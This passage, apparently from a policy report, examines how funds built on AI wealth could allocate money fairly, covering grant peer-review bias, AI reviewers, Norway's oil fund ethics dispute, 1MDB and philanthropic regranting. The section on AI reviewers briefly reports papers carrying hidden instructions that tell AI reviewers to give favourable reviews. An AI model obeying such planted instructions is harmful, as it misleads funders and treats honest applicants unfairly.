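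Researchers can be deterred from entering a field dominated by an established group even when nobody rejects their proposals or papers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied areas of biomedical research after 452 star scientists died early. The stars' collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with the stars published about 8% more articles, which were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been in a position to block grants or papers when they died. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field, though fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals. A fund's approval rates would not show this reluctance, because the outsiders would not have applied.

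### Do insiders know better?

The best evidence against keeping insiders off review panels comes from Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which used records of nearly 100,000 NIH applications, including rejected ones.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists whom reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so comparing related applicants with others would not separate favouritism from merit. Li instead compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members of NIH panels serve for years and carry more weight in the discussion than temporary members, who come for a single meeting. For example, two applicants might each be cited by two panel members, both permanent for the first applicant but only one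 permanent for the second. The citations are similar evidence of each applicant's quality, but the first applicant's two reviewers have more influence. If applicants like the first do better on average, the difference is due to favouritism rather than merit.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applications for the NIH's main type of grant usually rest on substantial early work, which scientists tend to publish whether or not they get the grant. She matched applications with articles that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and measured quality by citations to those articles.

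Li found favouritism, since applicants with more related permanent members had a better chance of funding than others whose applications were equally good. But those members also judged the quality of applications in their own area more accurately. Li estimated that treating every applicant as if they had no related reviewers would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by about 2% to 3%.

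A biased judge can make better choices than less informed outsiders. Suppose a panel can fund ten of twenty applications, and ten of the twenty are strong. Outsiders who only half follow the science might choose six strong applications and four weak ones. An insider might choose eight strong ones and give the last two grants to old allies with weak proposals. The insider has behaved badly, but the public still gets two more strong projects.

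It is much less clear how far this applies to a fund for AI wealth. The net gain from insiders was small, and Li measured it with citations, which partly reflect the tastes of the same insiders. NIH rules already kept reviewers away from applications by close colleagues, so she measured only the milder favouritism that remained. Her results don't support seating people with a financial stake. An average over thousands of medical grants could also hide the steady exclusion of one side in a divided field. In a field such as the economics of immigration, it may be better to seat insiders from both camps than to replace them with people who know nothing about the subject.

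Li's result also seems to conflict with that of Boudreau and colleagues, because she found that insiders were generous and they found that insiders were harsh. The most likely reason is that they measured different kinds of closeness. Li's reviewers could see the names of applicants whose work they had used, while Boudreau's reviewers saw only an anonymous proposal on a subject they knew well. If so, hiding names would remove some of the favouritism while keeping most of the reviewers' knowledge. Established scientists are hard to anonymise, though, because their proposals describe their own earlier work.

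### How much a score can tell

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise a good project. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with the publications and citations that resulted. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they controlled for the applicant's track record and institution. Reviewers therefore see something in a proposal that the applicant's CV does not show.

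Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the roughly 100,000 grants that had scored in the best 20%. Among those, the scores predicted productivity hardly better than chance. The two results are compatible, since a panel may be able to tell a good application from a mediocre one and still have little idea which of two good ones will turn out better. Most of the hard decisions are between good applications, and when the NIH can fund only the top fifth or less, its panels have to draw the line where their scores are least informative.

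Reviewers don't agree with one another in that range either. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications under conditions modelled on the NIH's own. The reviewers did not agree on quality in either their scores or their written comments. Two reviewers of the same application differed about as much as two reviewers of different ones. All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers can spot a bad proposal. Computer science conferences have run a broader test by sending some submissions to two committees. At NeurIPS 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

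Random disagreement among reviewers makes bias harder to detect. If honest scores for the same proposal range from 2 to 5, a reviewer who scores it one point worse because of the applicant's politics will look like a strict reviewer, and that point may decide the outcome. Random disagreement also weakens the standard defence against overrides, because a funder can fairly claim that its experts keep out bad science, but not that the 18th-ranked project was clearly better than the 25th. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among the good applications.

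### Would AI reviewers do better?

Language models are cheap and fast, and funders don't have to recruit them as they do human reviewers, but funders have mostly been careful with them. The NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI since 2023, because pasting an application into a chatbot breaks confidentiality. In Spain, the La Caixa Foundation has used models trained on its past applications to flag health proposals that look unlikely to succeed, which people then check. A model that learns from past decisions what earlier panels liked will also learn their prejudices.

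The largest trial so far used AI to help human reviewers. For the 2025 round of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose about 20,000 reviews and used a language model to privately send the reviewers comments on anything vague or mistaken. Of the reviewers who got comments, 27% revised their reviews. This kind of help is useful and leaves the verdict to the reviewer.

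Models that give the verdict themselves do less well. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a model grade about 9,000 versions of economics papers. It separated papers from strong and weak journals quite accurately, but it gave the same paper better marks when the author was a man, a famous economist or a member of a leading university. It also struggled to distinguish excellent papers from fakes written by another model. The model was small and is now well out of date, so the experiment is a poor guide to how accurate a current one would be. Human reviewers may be less swayed by prestige. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, an experiment with 4,147 scientists, found only slight signs that they rated work more highly when its author came from a prestigious university or country.

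Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats mostly agreed. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, which is close to the test a fund would want. It reported even-handed treatment in 94% or more of the pairs for four of the six models tested and in 66% for the worst. Anthropic makes two of the six, and one of those two was also the main grader. Both studies looked at how models answer users, and a model that writes balanced answers might still grade an application unfairly.

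The prejudices of three academics on a panel sometimes cancel out, but if a fund sends every application to one model, any slant in the model will affect them all. This difference matters more than any of these scores. Applicants will also soon learn what kind of application the model favours. Some researchers have already tried to cheat, and in 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review.

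The same uniformity makes a model far easier to check. A paired test with human reviewers is too expensive for most funders, but a fund could run a model on thousands of pairs in an afternoon, before the round opens, and publish the results with the exact instructions it gave the model. DOGE's one-line question to ChatGPT about humanities grants would have failed such a test. The fund would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier updated the model.

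A fund built on AI wealth has a further problem, because the company whose shares supply the money may also make the model that scores its critics' applications. Using models from several competing companies would reduce the risk, as would having people read every application on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest.

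## Can politicians be kept out of sovereign wealth funds?

A fund for AI wealth might hold shares for decades before anyone spends the proceeds, and politicians can misuse those investments as easily as a grants budget. A minister could use the fund to rescue a failing factory in a marginal district, punish a company whose politics the government dislikes, or lend money to friends. Norway has the best-known defences against such interference, but its parliament suspended one of them in November 2025, twelve days after the finance minister called for a review.

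### Norway's chain of command

The Norwegian state pays its net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which most people call the Oil Fund. Four bodies share control of the fund.

| Body | What it decides | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Endorses the main rules and passes the yearly budget | The next election |
| Finance ministry | Sets the investment strategy and the ethical guidelines | Does not choose individual companies |
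| Norges Bank, the central bank | Buys, sells and votes the shares | Must stay close to an index the ministry picks |
| Council on Ethics | Until November 2025, advised the bank on which companies to exclude | Could only advise, and the ministry appoints its members |

Norway's fund never chooses who receives its money. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap in its ordinary budget, and parliament debates in public how much to spend on pensions, hospitals or roads. Under a spending guideline, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3% a year. The fund held 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, so 3% is about 640 billion. The government expects withdrawals to pay for about 27% of its central budget in 2026. The guideline is a political agreement, and a future parliament could raise the percentage, just as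 politicians lowered it from 4% in 2017.

The managers have little freedom either. The ministry chooses a benchmark index of thousands of shares and bonds, with 70% in shares, and Norges Bank can depart from it only within set limits. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on that index. Over the past 20 years the fund has beaten the index by an average of only 0.12 percentage points a year, so a politician would gain little by pressuring the managers. The fund also invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to save a Norwegian shipyard.

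### The Caterpillar exclusion

The ethical guidelines leave more room for judgement. They require the exclusion of companies that make certain products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, but make exclusion optional for conduct such as contributing to serious human rights violations. The Council on Ethics investigated companies and published its recommendations, and Norges Bank's board decided. Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice, according to the council's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. In seven cases it put a company under observation when the council had recommended exclusion.

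In the summer of 2025 the fund was criticized at home for owning part of Bet Shemesh Engines, an Israeli company that services fighter jet engines. On 5 August the finance ministry asked the bank to review its Israeli investments and consider new measures. *Government Pension Fund Global* (2025), Norges Bank's reply to the ministry, explains that the bank decided that same day to take its Israeli shares back from outside managers. It then sold its stakes in 11 companies that were not in the index, although the council had not recommended excluding any of them. The bank described this as standard procedure when it ends an outside manager's contract. Even so, the fund's Israeli holdings fell from 61 companies to 38 in about six weeks without any minister ordering a sale.

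Three days after the ministry's letter, the bank's board decided to exclude six more companies on the council's advice. Five were Israeli banks or their owners. The sixth was Caterpillar, the American manufacturer whose bulldozers the council said Israeli authorities were using to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. In Norges Bank's *Decisions on exclusion*, the board said it had not independently assessed every aspect of the recommendations but found them sufficiently substantiated.

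Washington objected as soon as the fund announced the sale. The State Department was "very troubled", and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs and visa bans, as Singh and Fouche (2025) reported in *US 'very troubled' by Norway wealth fund's divestment from Caterpillar*. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, replied that the bank had made the decision independently and that it was "not a political decision". He described the procedure accurately, but foreign critics had some reason to doubt him, since his ministry writes the guidelines, appoints the council and had just asked the bank about its Israeli shares.

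### Parliament suspends the rules

Two months later Stoltenberg argued that the guidelines themselves had become a danger. He said the fund might also have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because they too do work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He feared that the Caterpillar case had set a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) estimated that up to $230 billion of technology shares were at risk, about 11% of the fund.

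On 4 November parliament backed the change by 85 votes to 17, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported. The Labour government won with the votes of the conservative opposition, against its parliamentary allies. Three days later the Norwegian Ministry of Finance issued temporary guidelines, described in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The council may still investigate companies, but it can no longer recommend excluding them, and the bank can no longer exclude companies on ethical grounds. The bank can talk to companies, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary mandate. The council now sends its findings to the bank privately, so the public can't see which companies it considers unacceptable.

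Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the council in protest. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she argued that the technology shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality". The old guidelines partly support her, because the board could have rejected a recommendation to sell Amazon or tried talking to the company first. But the board would have had to explain in public why it treated Amazon more gently than Caterpillar, and it had usually followed the council's advice. Stoltenberg's worry was reasonable, but he did not need to suspend every conduct case to address it. Parliament could have clarified what counts as contributing to a violation while the old rules stayed in force.

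It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. Graham's threats were public and the suspension followed within ten weeks, but Stoltenberg gave a financial reason that would have applied even without the threats. This is not an established case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because nobody has shown that the threats influenced the vote.

The exclusions look less like viewpoint screening than some American critics suggested. By the Council on Ethics' count, nearly one decision in four over the decade concerned a company with ties to a conflict in Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the West Bank, and the 88 excluded companies come from 22 countries. The council judged companies on their conduct rather than their managers' beliefs. It could still have been uneven in choosing whom to investigate, because it relied heavily on press and charity reports, and a conflict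 that journalists cover closely will produce more cases than one they cannot reach.

The suspension also treated companies unequally, because those already excluded stayed out of the fund while others with similar conduct became safe from exclusion for as long as the temporary rules last. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* objects that a large enough company is now effectively protected whatever it does. This matters for a fund built from AI shares, which would by design depend on a few giant companies.

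### What the review proposed

A commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, reported on 15 October 2026. Its proposals would let exclusions resume but change who decides. The council would assess whether a company's conduct was unacceptable without recommending a response, and Norges Bank would normally try to influence the company before excluding it. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the bank would still publish its reasons for each exclusion. But Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warned that the proposals could greatly weaken independent scrutiny and reduce transparency. The most important cases to publish would be those in which the council found serious violations and the bank kept the shares, because money might have outweighed ethics in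 those decisions.

The commission also proposed letting the fund buy shares in nuclear weapons producers based in recognised nuclear-weapon states allied with Norway, which in practice means the United States, Britain and France. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund cannot invest in the companies behind them. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party supported the change because he thinks the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy. But the exception depends on foreign policy, since it would admit a French missile maker and reject a Chinese one making the same product. The existing ban also rests on a moral judgement. No rule on nuclear weapons could be neutral, so the best Norway can do is have parliament set it openly.

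The temporary rules remain until a new framework replaces them. The government will make its own proposal after a public consultation. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, oppose investing in nuclear weapons, as do some senior Labour figures. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, so Labour could again seek a majority with parties on the right.

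No minister picked a share to buy or sell during the dispute. Norway has kept politicians out of individual investments but left them in charge of the rules, which an ordinary majority changed in less than two weeks.

### What happens when politicians sit on the board

Many funds let politicians much closer to the investments. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in running them were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to profits, and that ratio tended to fall over the following year. Funds that used outside managers tended to buy into industries where the ratio was lower, and it tended to rise over the following year.

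Investing at home is not necessarily a mistake, since a poor country may want its fund to build local industry. Buying when prices are high is harder to defend. Bernstein and his colleagues think the pattern reflects politicians' short-term economic goals, such as supporting a popular sector, at the expense of long-run returns. They cannot rule out that governments that put politicians on a fund's board would have invested badly anyway.

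American public pension funds provide a better test because laws passed decades ago set the makeup of many of their boards, and a fund's recent results cannot have caused those laws. In *Political Representation and Governance* (2018), Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh examined the private equity investments of more than 200 of these funds from 1990 to 2011. Funds with more state officials on their boards earned lower returns, even though these officials had relatively strong financial education and experience. The gap was larger where the officials had received more political donations from the finance industry, and part of it came from poor choices that looked politically convenient.

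Boards dominated by elected representatives of the pension members also did worse than others, though by less. Andonov and his colleagues attribute this to the representatives' lack of financial experience. A fund can therefore lose money through knowledgeable trustees with the wrong incentives or well-meaning trustees who know too little. Training would help the second group but do almost nothing to fix the first group's incentives. Giving beneficiaries seats on an AI fund's board would improve the fund's legitimacy, but the fund should expect to pay for training and independent advice.

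### The looting of 1MDB

Malaysia's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to attract investment and develop the economy. US prosecutors allege that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it by 2015 and spent some of the money on yachts, paintings and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

The theft began almost at once. In 2009 the fund agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, an oil company. It sent $700 million of this to another company, controlled by the Malaysian financier Jho Low, who had no official position at 1MDB. The chairman of the board resigned soon afterwards. In 2012 and 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs helped the fund borrow another $6.5 billion and earned about $600 million in fees. In 2013 about $681 million reached the personal bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak.

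Norway's fund has several controls that 1MDB lacked. Norway invests money the state has already earned, whereas 1MDB borrowed most of its money, some of it with a government guarantee, so it could keep growing without a surplus. Najib was prime minister and finance minister and chaired 1MDB's board of advisers, and the fund's articles required his written approval for major decisions, so nobody could block his investment decisions. Norway's fund buys mostly listed shares, which have public prices, while 1MDB put money into private ventures whose value outsiders could not check. 1MDB also changed its auditors twice in its first few years after disagreements over its accounts.

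Najib also interfered with the remaining safeguard, the police and the courts. In 2015 he replaced the attorney general, who was helping to investigate the fund, and the government later made the national auditor's report on 1MDB an official secret. Malaysia's own institutions could not hold him to account, but foreign investigators and journalists pursued the case, and voters removed him from office in 2018. He went to prison in 2022 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary. In December 2025 a court convicted him in the main 1MDB case and sentenced him to a further 15 years, rejecting his claim that the money in his bank accounts was a gift from Saudi royalty.

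A charter with independent directors would not have been enough here, because the person who most needed checking could dismiss or ignore everyone meant to check him. The most useful protections for an AI fund would be ones that the country's leader cannot remove alone, such as foreign custody of the shares and a requirement that two separate bodies approve payments.

### What transparency scores measure

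In 2008 a group of governments with sovereign wealth funds agreed on 24 voluntary standards called the Santiago Principles. They wanted to reassure countries such as the United States, where politicians feared that foreign governments would use their funds for political ends. Under the principles, a fund should publish its objectives and governance arrangements, let its managers make day-to-day decisions independently of its owner, and invest on financial grounds or disclose any other motive. No authority enforces the principles, and each fund reports on its own compliance. The countries that drew them up included Libya under Muammar Gaddafi and Equatorial Guinea under Teodoro Obiang.

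Researchers and companies also score these funds. One of the best-known scores, the Linaburg-Maduell index, gives a fund up to ten points for disclosures such as audited annual reports, the size of its holdings and its office address. Angola's fund scored eight out of ten in the mid-2010s, when the president's son was its chairman and a company run by one of the son's business associates managed most of its money. After a new president took over, Angola dismissed the chairman and recovered about $3 billion in assets from the manager.

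A high transparency score is good evidence that outsiders can see a fund's paperwork, but only weak evidence that politicians stay out of its decisions. It is also a poor guide to returns, because a fund can publish detailed, accurate accounts of bad investments. Norway's fund ranks near the top of every transparency table, and its openness let American senators read why it had sold its Caterpillar shares. Disclosure makes political pressure easier to see but may also attract more of it. It is still worth having, because without it nobody could see the pressure, and researchers needed published results to find the cost of politicians on pension boards.

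### American states on both sides of the climate dispute

American states have pushed their investment funds in opposite political directions. In 2021 Maine told its treasurer and its public pension fund to sell their fossil fuel shares by 2026, as far as their duties to savers allowed. The same year Texas told its funds to sell shares in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies. In 2024 the Texas Permanent School Fund, which invests oil and land income to support public schools, withdrew about $8.5 billion from the asset manager BlackRock because state officials considered it hostile to oil and gas.

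Both laws put a political aim ahead of the choices of professional managers. Maine excludes a company for what it sells, while the Texas law depends partly on motive, because it exempts companies that avoid fossil fuels for an "ordinary business purpose". A bank can stop lending to coal mines because they lose money, but may be excluded if it stops because of climate change, which makes the Texas law closer to viewpoint screening. Its supporters reply that the banks first used other people's savings for climate policy, which is a fair complaint about any manager who did so without the savers' consent.

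Both sides' restrictions cost money. In 2016 a consultant estimated that the Californian pension fund CalPERS had missed about $3 billion in gains since it stopped buying tobacco shares, and the board voted to keep and extend the ban. In 2023 Indiana's pension system warned that a bill against environmental investing could cost it $6.7 billion over ten years, and Republican legislators rewrote the bill to remove almost all of the estimated cost. Related Texas laws drove several large banks out of the market for local government bonds. In *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that the reduced competition would cost Texan borrowers an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on $32 billion of debt.

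Indiana's method is the easiest to copy. Legislators saw a cost estimate before they voted and changed the bill in response. A fund for AI wealth could require the same kind of estimate for every exclusion, whether of an oil company or a company accused of "woke" policies.

### Washington becomes a shareholder

In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draw up a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. The deadline passed without a published plan, and the government began taking stakes in individual companies instead. In July, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earths miner, and became its largest shareholder.

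The largest early deal was with the chipmaker Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government just under 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money that Intel had been awarded under a 2022 law but had not yet received. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its factories.

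Support for the deal crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders approved because he thought taxpayers who subsidise a company should share its profits, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made much the same argument. The Republican senator Rand Paul called the deal a step towards socialism.

OpenAI's offer would extend this approach to AI. In July 2026 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the company had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund, and that talks with White House officials had gone on for more than a year. The reports describe a proposal, not a signed agreement. The proposed stake is far smaller than the half of each large AI company that the Sanders bill would take.

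If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. A fund following Norway's 3% guideline could spend $1.5 billion of that a year, less than $5 a person. That is a modest sum for the public, and the company might be buying goodwill from its regulators cheaply.

### Regulating a company you partly own

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the proposal raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. The federal government decides how strictly to test AI models, which chips companies can export and whether a merger breaks competition law. It also buys AI services. If it owned part of OpenAI, a decision that hurt the company would also reduce the value of a public asset, and a decision that hurt a rival might increase it.

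Evidence suggests that governments go easier on organisations they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act more often and were less likely to be penalised for it. But governments owned these organisations outright, and regulators may find it awkward to fine a town that would pass the bill to its residents. A 5% stake would presumably have a much weaker effect.

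A deal with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD is closer to the AI case. In August 2025 they agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Export controls exist to protect national security, and the payments gave the government a financial reason to relax them.

Defenders of public stakes reasonably reply that the government already profits when companies do, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, and few people think this corrupts every regulator. The income from a 5% stake would be small by comparison, and $50 billion is less than 1% of annual federal spending. Defenders can also point to Intel, where the government promised to be a mostly passive shareholder.

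The tax comparison works well for the industry as a whole but badly for competition within it. Tax applies to every company, so it gives the Treasury no reason to prefer OpenAI's profits to Anthropic's, but a stake in one of them would. Equal stakes in all the large AI companies would remove most of that favouritism, but would still leave a new competitor at a disadvantage if the government owned no stake in it.

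The politics may also matter more than the amount of money. A president who announces a deal wants it to look successful, and a falling share price would embarrass him even if the Treasury lost little. A president can also put pressure on the company. Trump attacked Intel's chief executive before the government owned any shares, and a promise to vote passively does not stop a president from calling the company. With an AI company, a president might ask for changes to how its models answer political questions.

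Norway largely avoids these conflicts because its fund owns small stakes in more than 7,000 companies, nearly all of which other governments regulate. The United States could also keep its stakes small, but it would regulate most of the companies in an American AI fund, because most of them are American.

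## Whose preferences do regrantors follow?

The donor behind a regrantor can shape its grants without reading any applications, even if private philanthropy keeps AI money away from ministers and presidents.

### Who decides at each step

The simplest arrangement is a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity such as Fidelity Charitable. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction that year and later suggests which charities should receive the money. The public charity legally owns the money and may refuse a suggestion, but it seldom does, because the donor could take future gifts elsewhere. Its tax return lists the grants but not which donor suggested each one.

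Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, employs staff to research causes and recommend grants. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. The couple usually accept the staff's recommendations but make the final decisions themselves.

Other donors rely on individuals to recommend grants. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave more than 100 people their own budgets. By the middle of the year they had recommended 168 grants worth about $31 million, and the fund's staff checked each one for legal problems and conflicts of interest. Manifund, a small American charity, started a similar programme in 2023 with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. A regrantor can back an unknown researcher within days, faster than most foundations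 can. But the Future Fund's regrantors all depended on the same source of money. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and many people never received the money they had been promised.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with donations from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. It has no large endowment and mainly runs application rounds for donors. According to its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the donors choose four to twelve "recommenders" for each round, and a computer program turns the recommenders' valuations into proposed grants.

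| Route | Who picks recipients | Who can refuse | How the donor keeps influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | The donor | The charity that holds the account | Suggests every grant |
| Coefficient Giving | Professional staff | Good Ventures or another donor | Sets the causes and budgets |
| Individual regrantors | One person with a fixed budget | Staff of the host organisation | Chooses the regrantors and renews their budgets |
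| SFF | Several recommenders, through a program | The donors | Decides how much to trust each recommender |

### How SFF combines opinions

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a recommender enters how much good the first dollar would do and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. By default, the value of each added dollar falls in a straight line between those points. The program then hands out the money in steps of $1,000. At each step it picks a recommender, whose $1,000 goes to the applicant he or she thinks would use it best, given what each has already received.

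Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, Ada and Bo, direct $60,000 each, and they take turns.

| Applicant | Ada's value per dollar | Bo's value per dollar | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10, falling to 0 at $100,000 | 6, falling to 0 at $60,000 | $50,000 |
| School | 6, falling to 0 at $60,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Campaign | 0 | 10, falling to 0 at $100,000 | $60,000 |

Ada gives her first $40,000 to the clinic. At that point, she values another dollar there at 6, the same as the school's first dollar, so she splits her last $20,000 evenly between them. Bo likes the clinic too, but Ada's money has already met its most urgent needs, so he gives everything to the campaign.

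The campaign therefore gets the largest grant even though Ada sees no value in it. If she thought it harmful and scored it minus 10, and a panel averaged her score with Bo's, the campaign would get nothing, the clinic $80,000 and the school $40,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose its design on purpose, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. One enthusiast can thus save a proposal on an unpopular subject that one hostile reviewer could block on an ordinary panel. The enthusiast may be wrong, or may be helping a friend. SFF marks grants that a recommender publicly disowns, and in 2024 two recommenders disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules.

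The method also rewards strategic giving. If Bo knows that Ada will fund the clinic, he can spend his whole budget on a project nobody else likes. This does no harm if his project is good, but if Ada reasons the same way about Bo, the clinic they both like could be underfunded.

The donor's trust in each recommender matters as much as the recommenders' opinions. If the donor let Ada direct $100,000 and Bo only $20,000, the campaign would get $20,000 and the clinic $70,000, even though neither had changed their valuations. In a real round, the donor enters a curve for each recommender, much as the recommenders do for applicants, and can adjust the final amounts.

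### A left track and a right track

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to stop one political outlook from dominating. Since 2024 it has run "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks beside its main one, each with reviewers who particularly care about that value. Its *S-Process Tracks* argues that a bipartisan panel can neglect values that only the left or only the right is championing at the time. SFF adds that neither track is meant to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

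The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its Freedom and Fairness reviewers to direct between $2 million and $4 million each in 2025. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Freedom reviewers directed $13.99 million and the Fairness reviewers $1.8 million. But applicants who aimed only at fairness received more ($3.6 million) than those who aimed only at freedom ($1.11 million), and most of the money went to applicants who had chosen both or neither. The Freedom reviewers put much of their share into AI safety research, which is close to Tallinn's own priorities. Separate reviewers can give each side a hearing, but the donor still decides how much money to give on each reviewer's advice.

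To be sure of reaching the recommenders, applicants must also first win a small "speculation grant" from someone chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. It does not say how many applicants failed to get one, which would be the best measure of how much screening happens before anyone enters a valuation.

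### Good Ventures drops some causes

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of yearly grants, and would not expand into new ones for the time being. It did not publish a full list, but people who worked in the affected fields soon identified several, including the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, the suffering of wild animals, and the question of whether AI systems could have experiences.

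Moskovitz gave his reasons in online discussions, arguing that controversial causes used up his attention, energy and goodwill as well as his money. Nobody has a right to a private donor's money, and a donor who takes the blame for a grant can fairly refuse it. But Open Philanthropy's staff had thought these causes worth funding. The decision in effect overrode their judgment and ruled out whole subjects in advance, so outsiders had no rejected applications to examine.

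Some critics believed that politics had played a part. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, an online forum where the "rationalist" community writes about reasoning and AI risk. He claimed that Good Ventures had also become unwilling to fund much of that community, along with right-of-centre groups working on AI policy. Habryka had a stake in the dispute because Lightcone had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Without a published list of exclusions, outsiders could not confirm or refute his claim.

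Later grants are evidence against any lasting ban. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. The fund lists $3.01 million from him to Lightcone, his largest grant in the round, and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. These grants reveal little about his views in 2024, but they suggest that a donor's money can go to different recipients when different people recommend the grants.

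### Do shared networks narrow the choice?

The AI safety field is small, and many of its funders, reviewers and grantees know one another. A 2021 SFF round gave away $9.6 million, mostly to organisations that presented themselves as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. SFF has no formal tie to the movement. In 2025 the head of an AI advocacy group that had run short of money reviewed the careers of grant-making staff at five AI safety funders. He found that none had made grants at a traditional foundation, and he complained that the funders used no written scoring criteria. He was a disappointed applicant, but a fund that publishes its criteria can answer such complaints much more easily.

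Two of the six main-track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. SFF recommended $1.6 million for the institute in that round, mostly as a promise to match other people's donations. SFF's rules stop recommenders from funding an organisation where they have a conflict of interest, and nearly all of this sum came from the Freedom reviewers. But a small field will always contain reviewers who respect each other's work, much like the NIH panel members who favoured scientists they had cited.

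Defenders of private giving reply that no single foundation needs to be balanced. A conservative donor can fund what a liberal one refuses, so many biased funders together may support a wider range of work than one careful public council. The argument is strong in American politics, where large foundations exist on both sides. The political theorist Rob Reich objects in *Just Giving* (2018) that this variety mostly reflects what rich people like. A cause with poor supporters and no rich ones can be turned down by every foundation.

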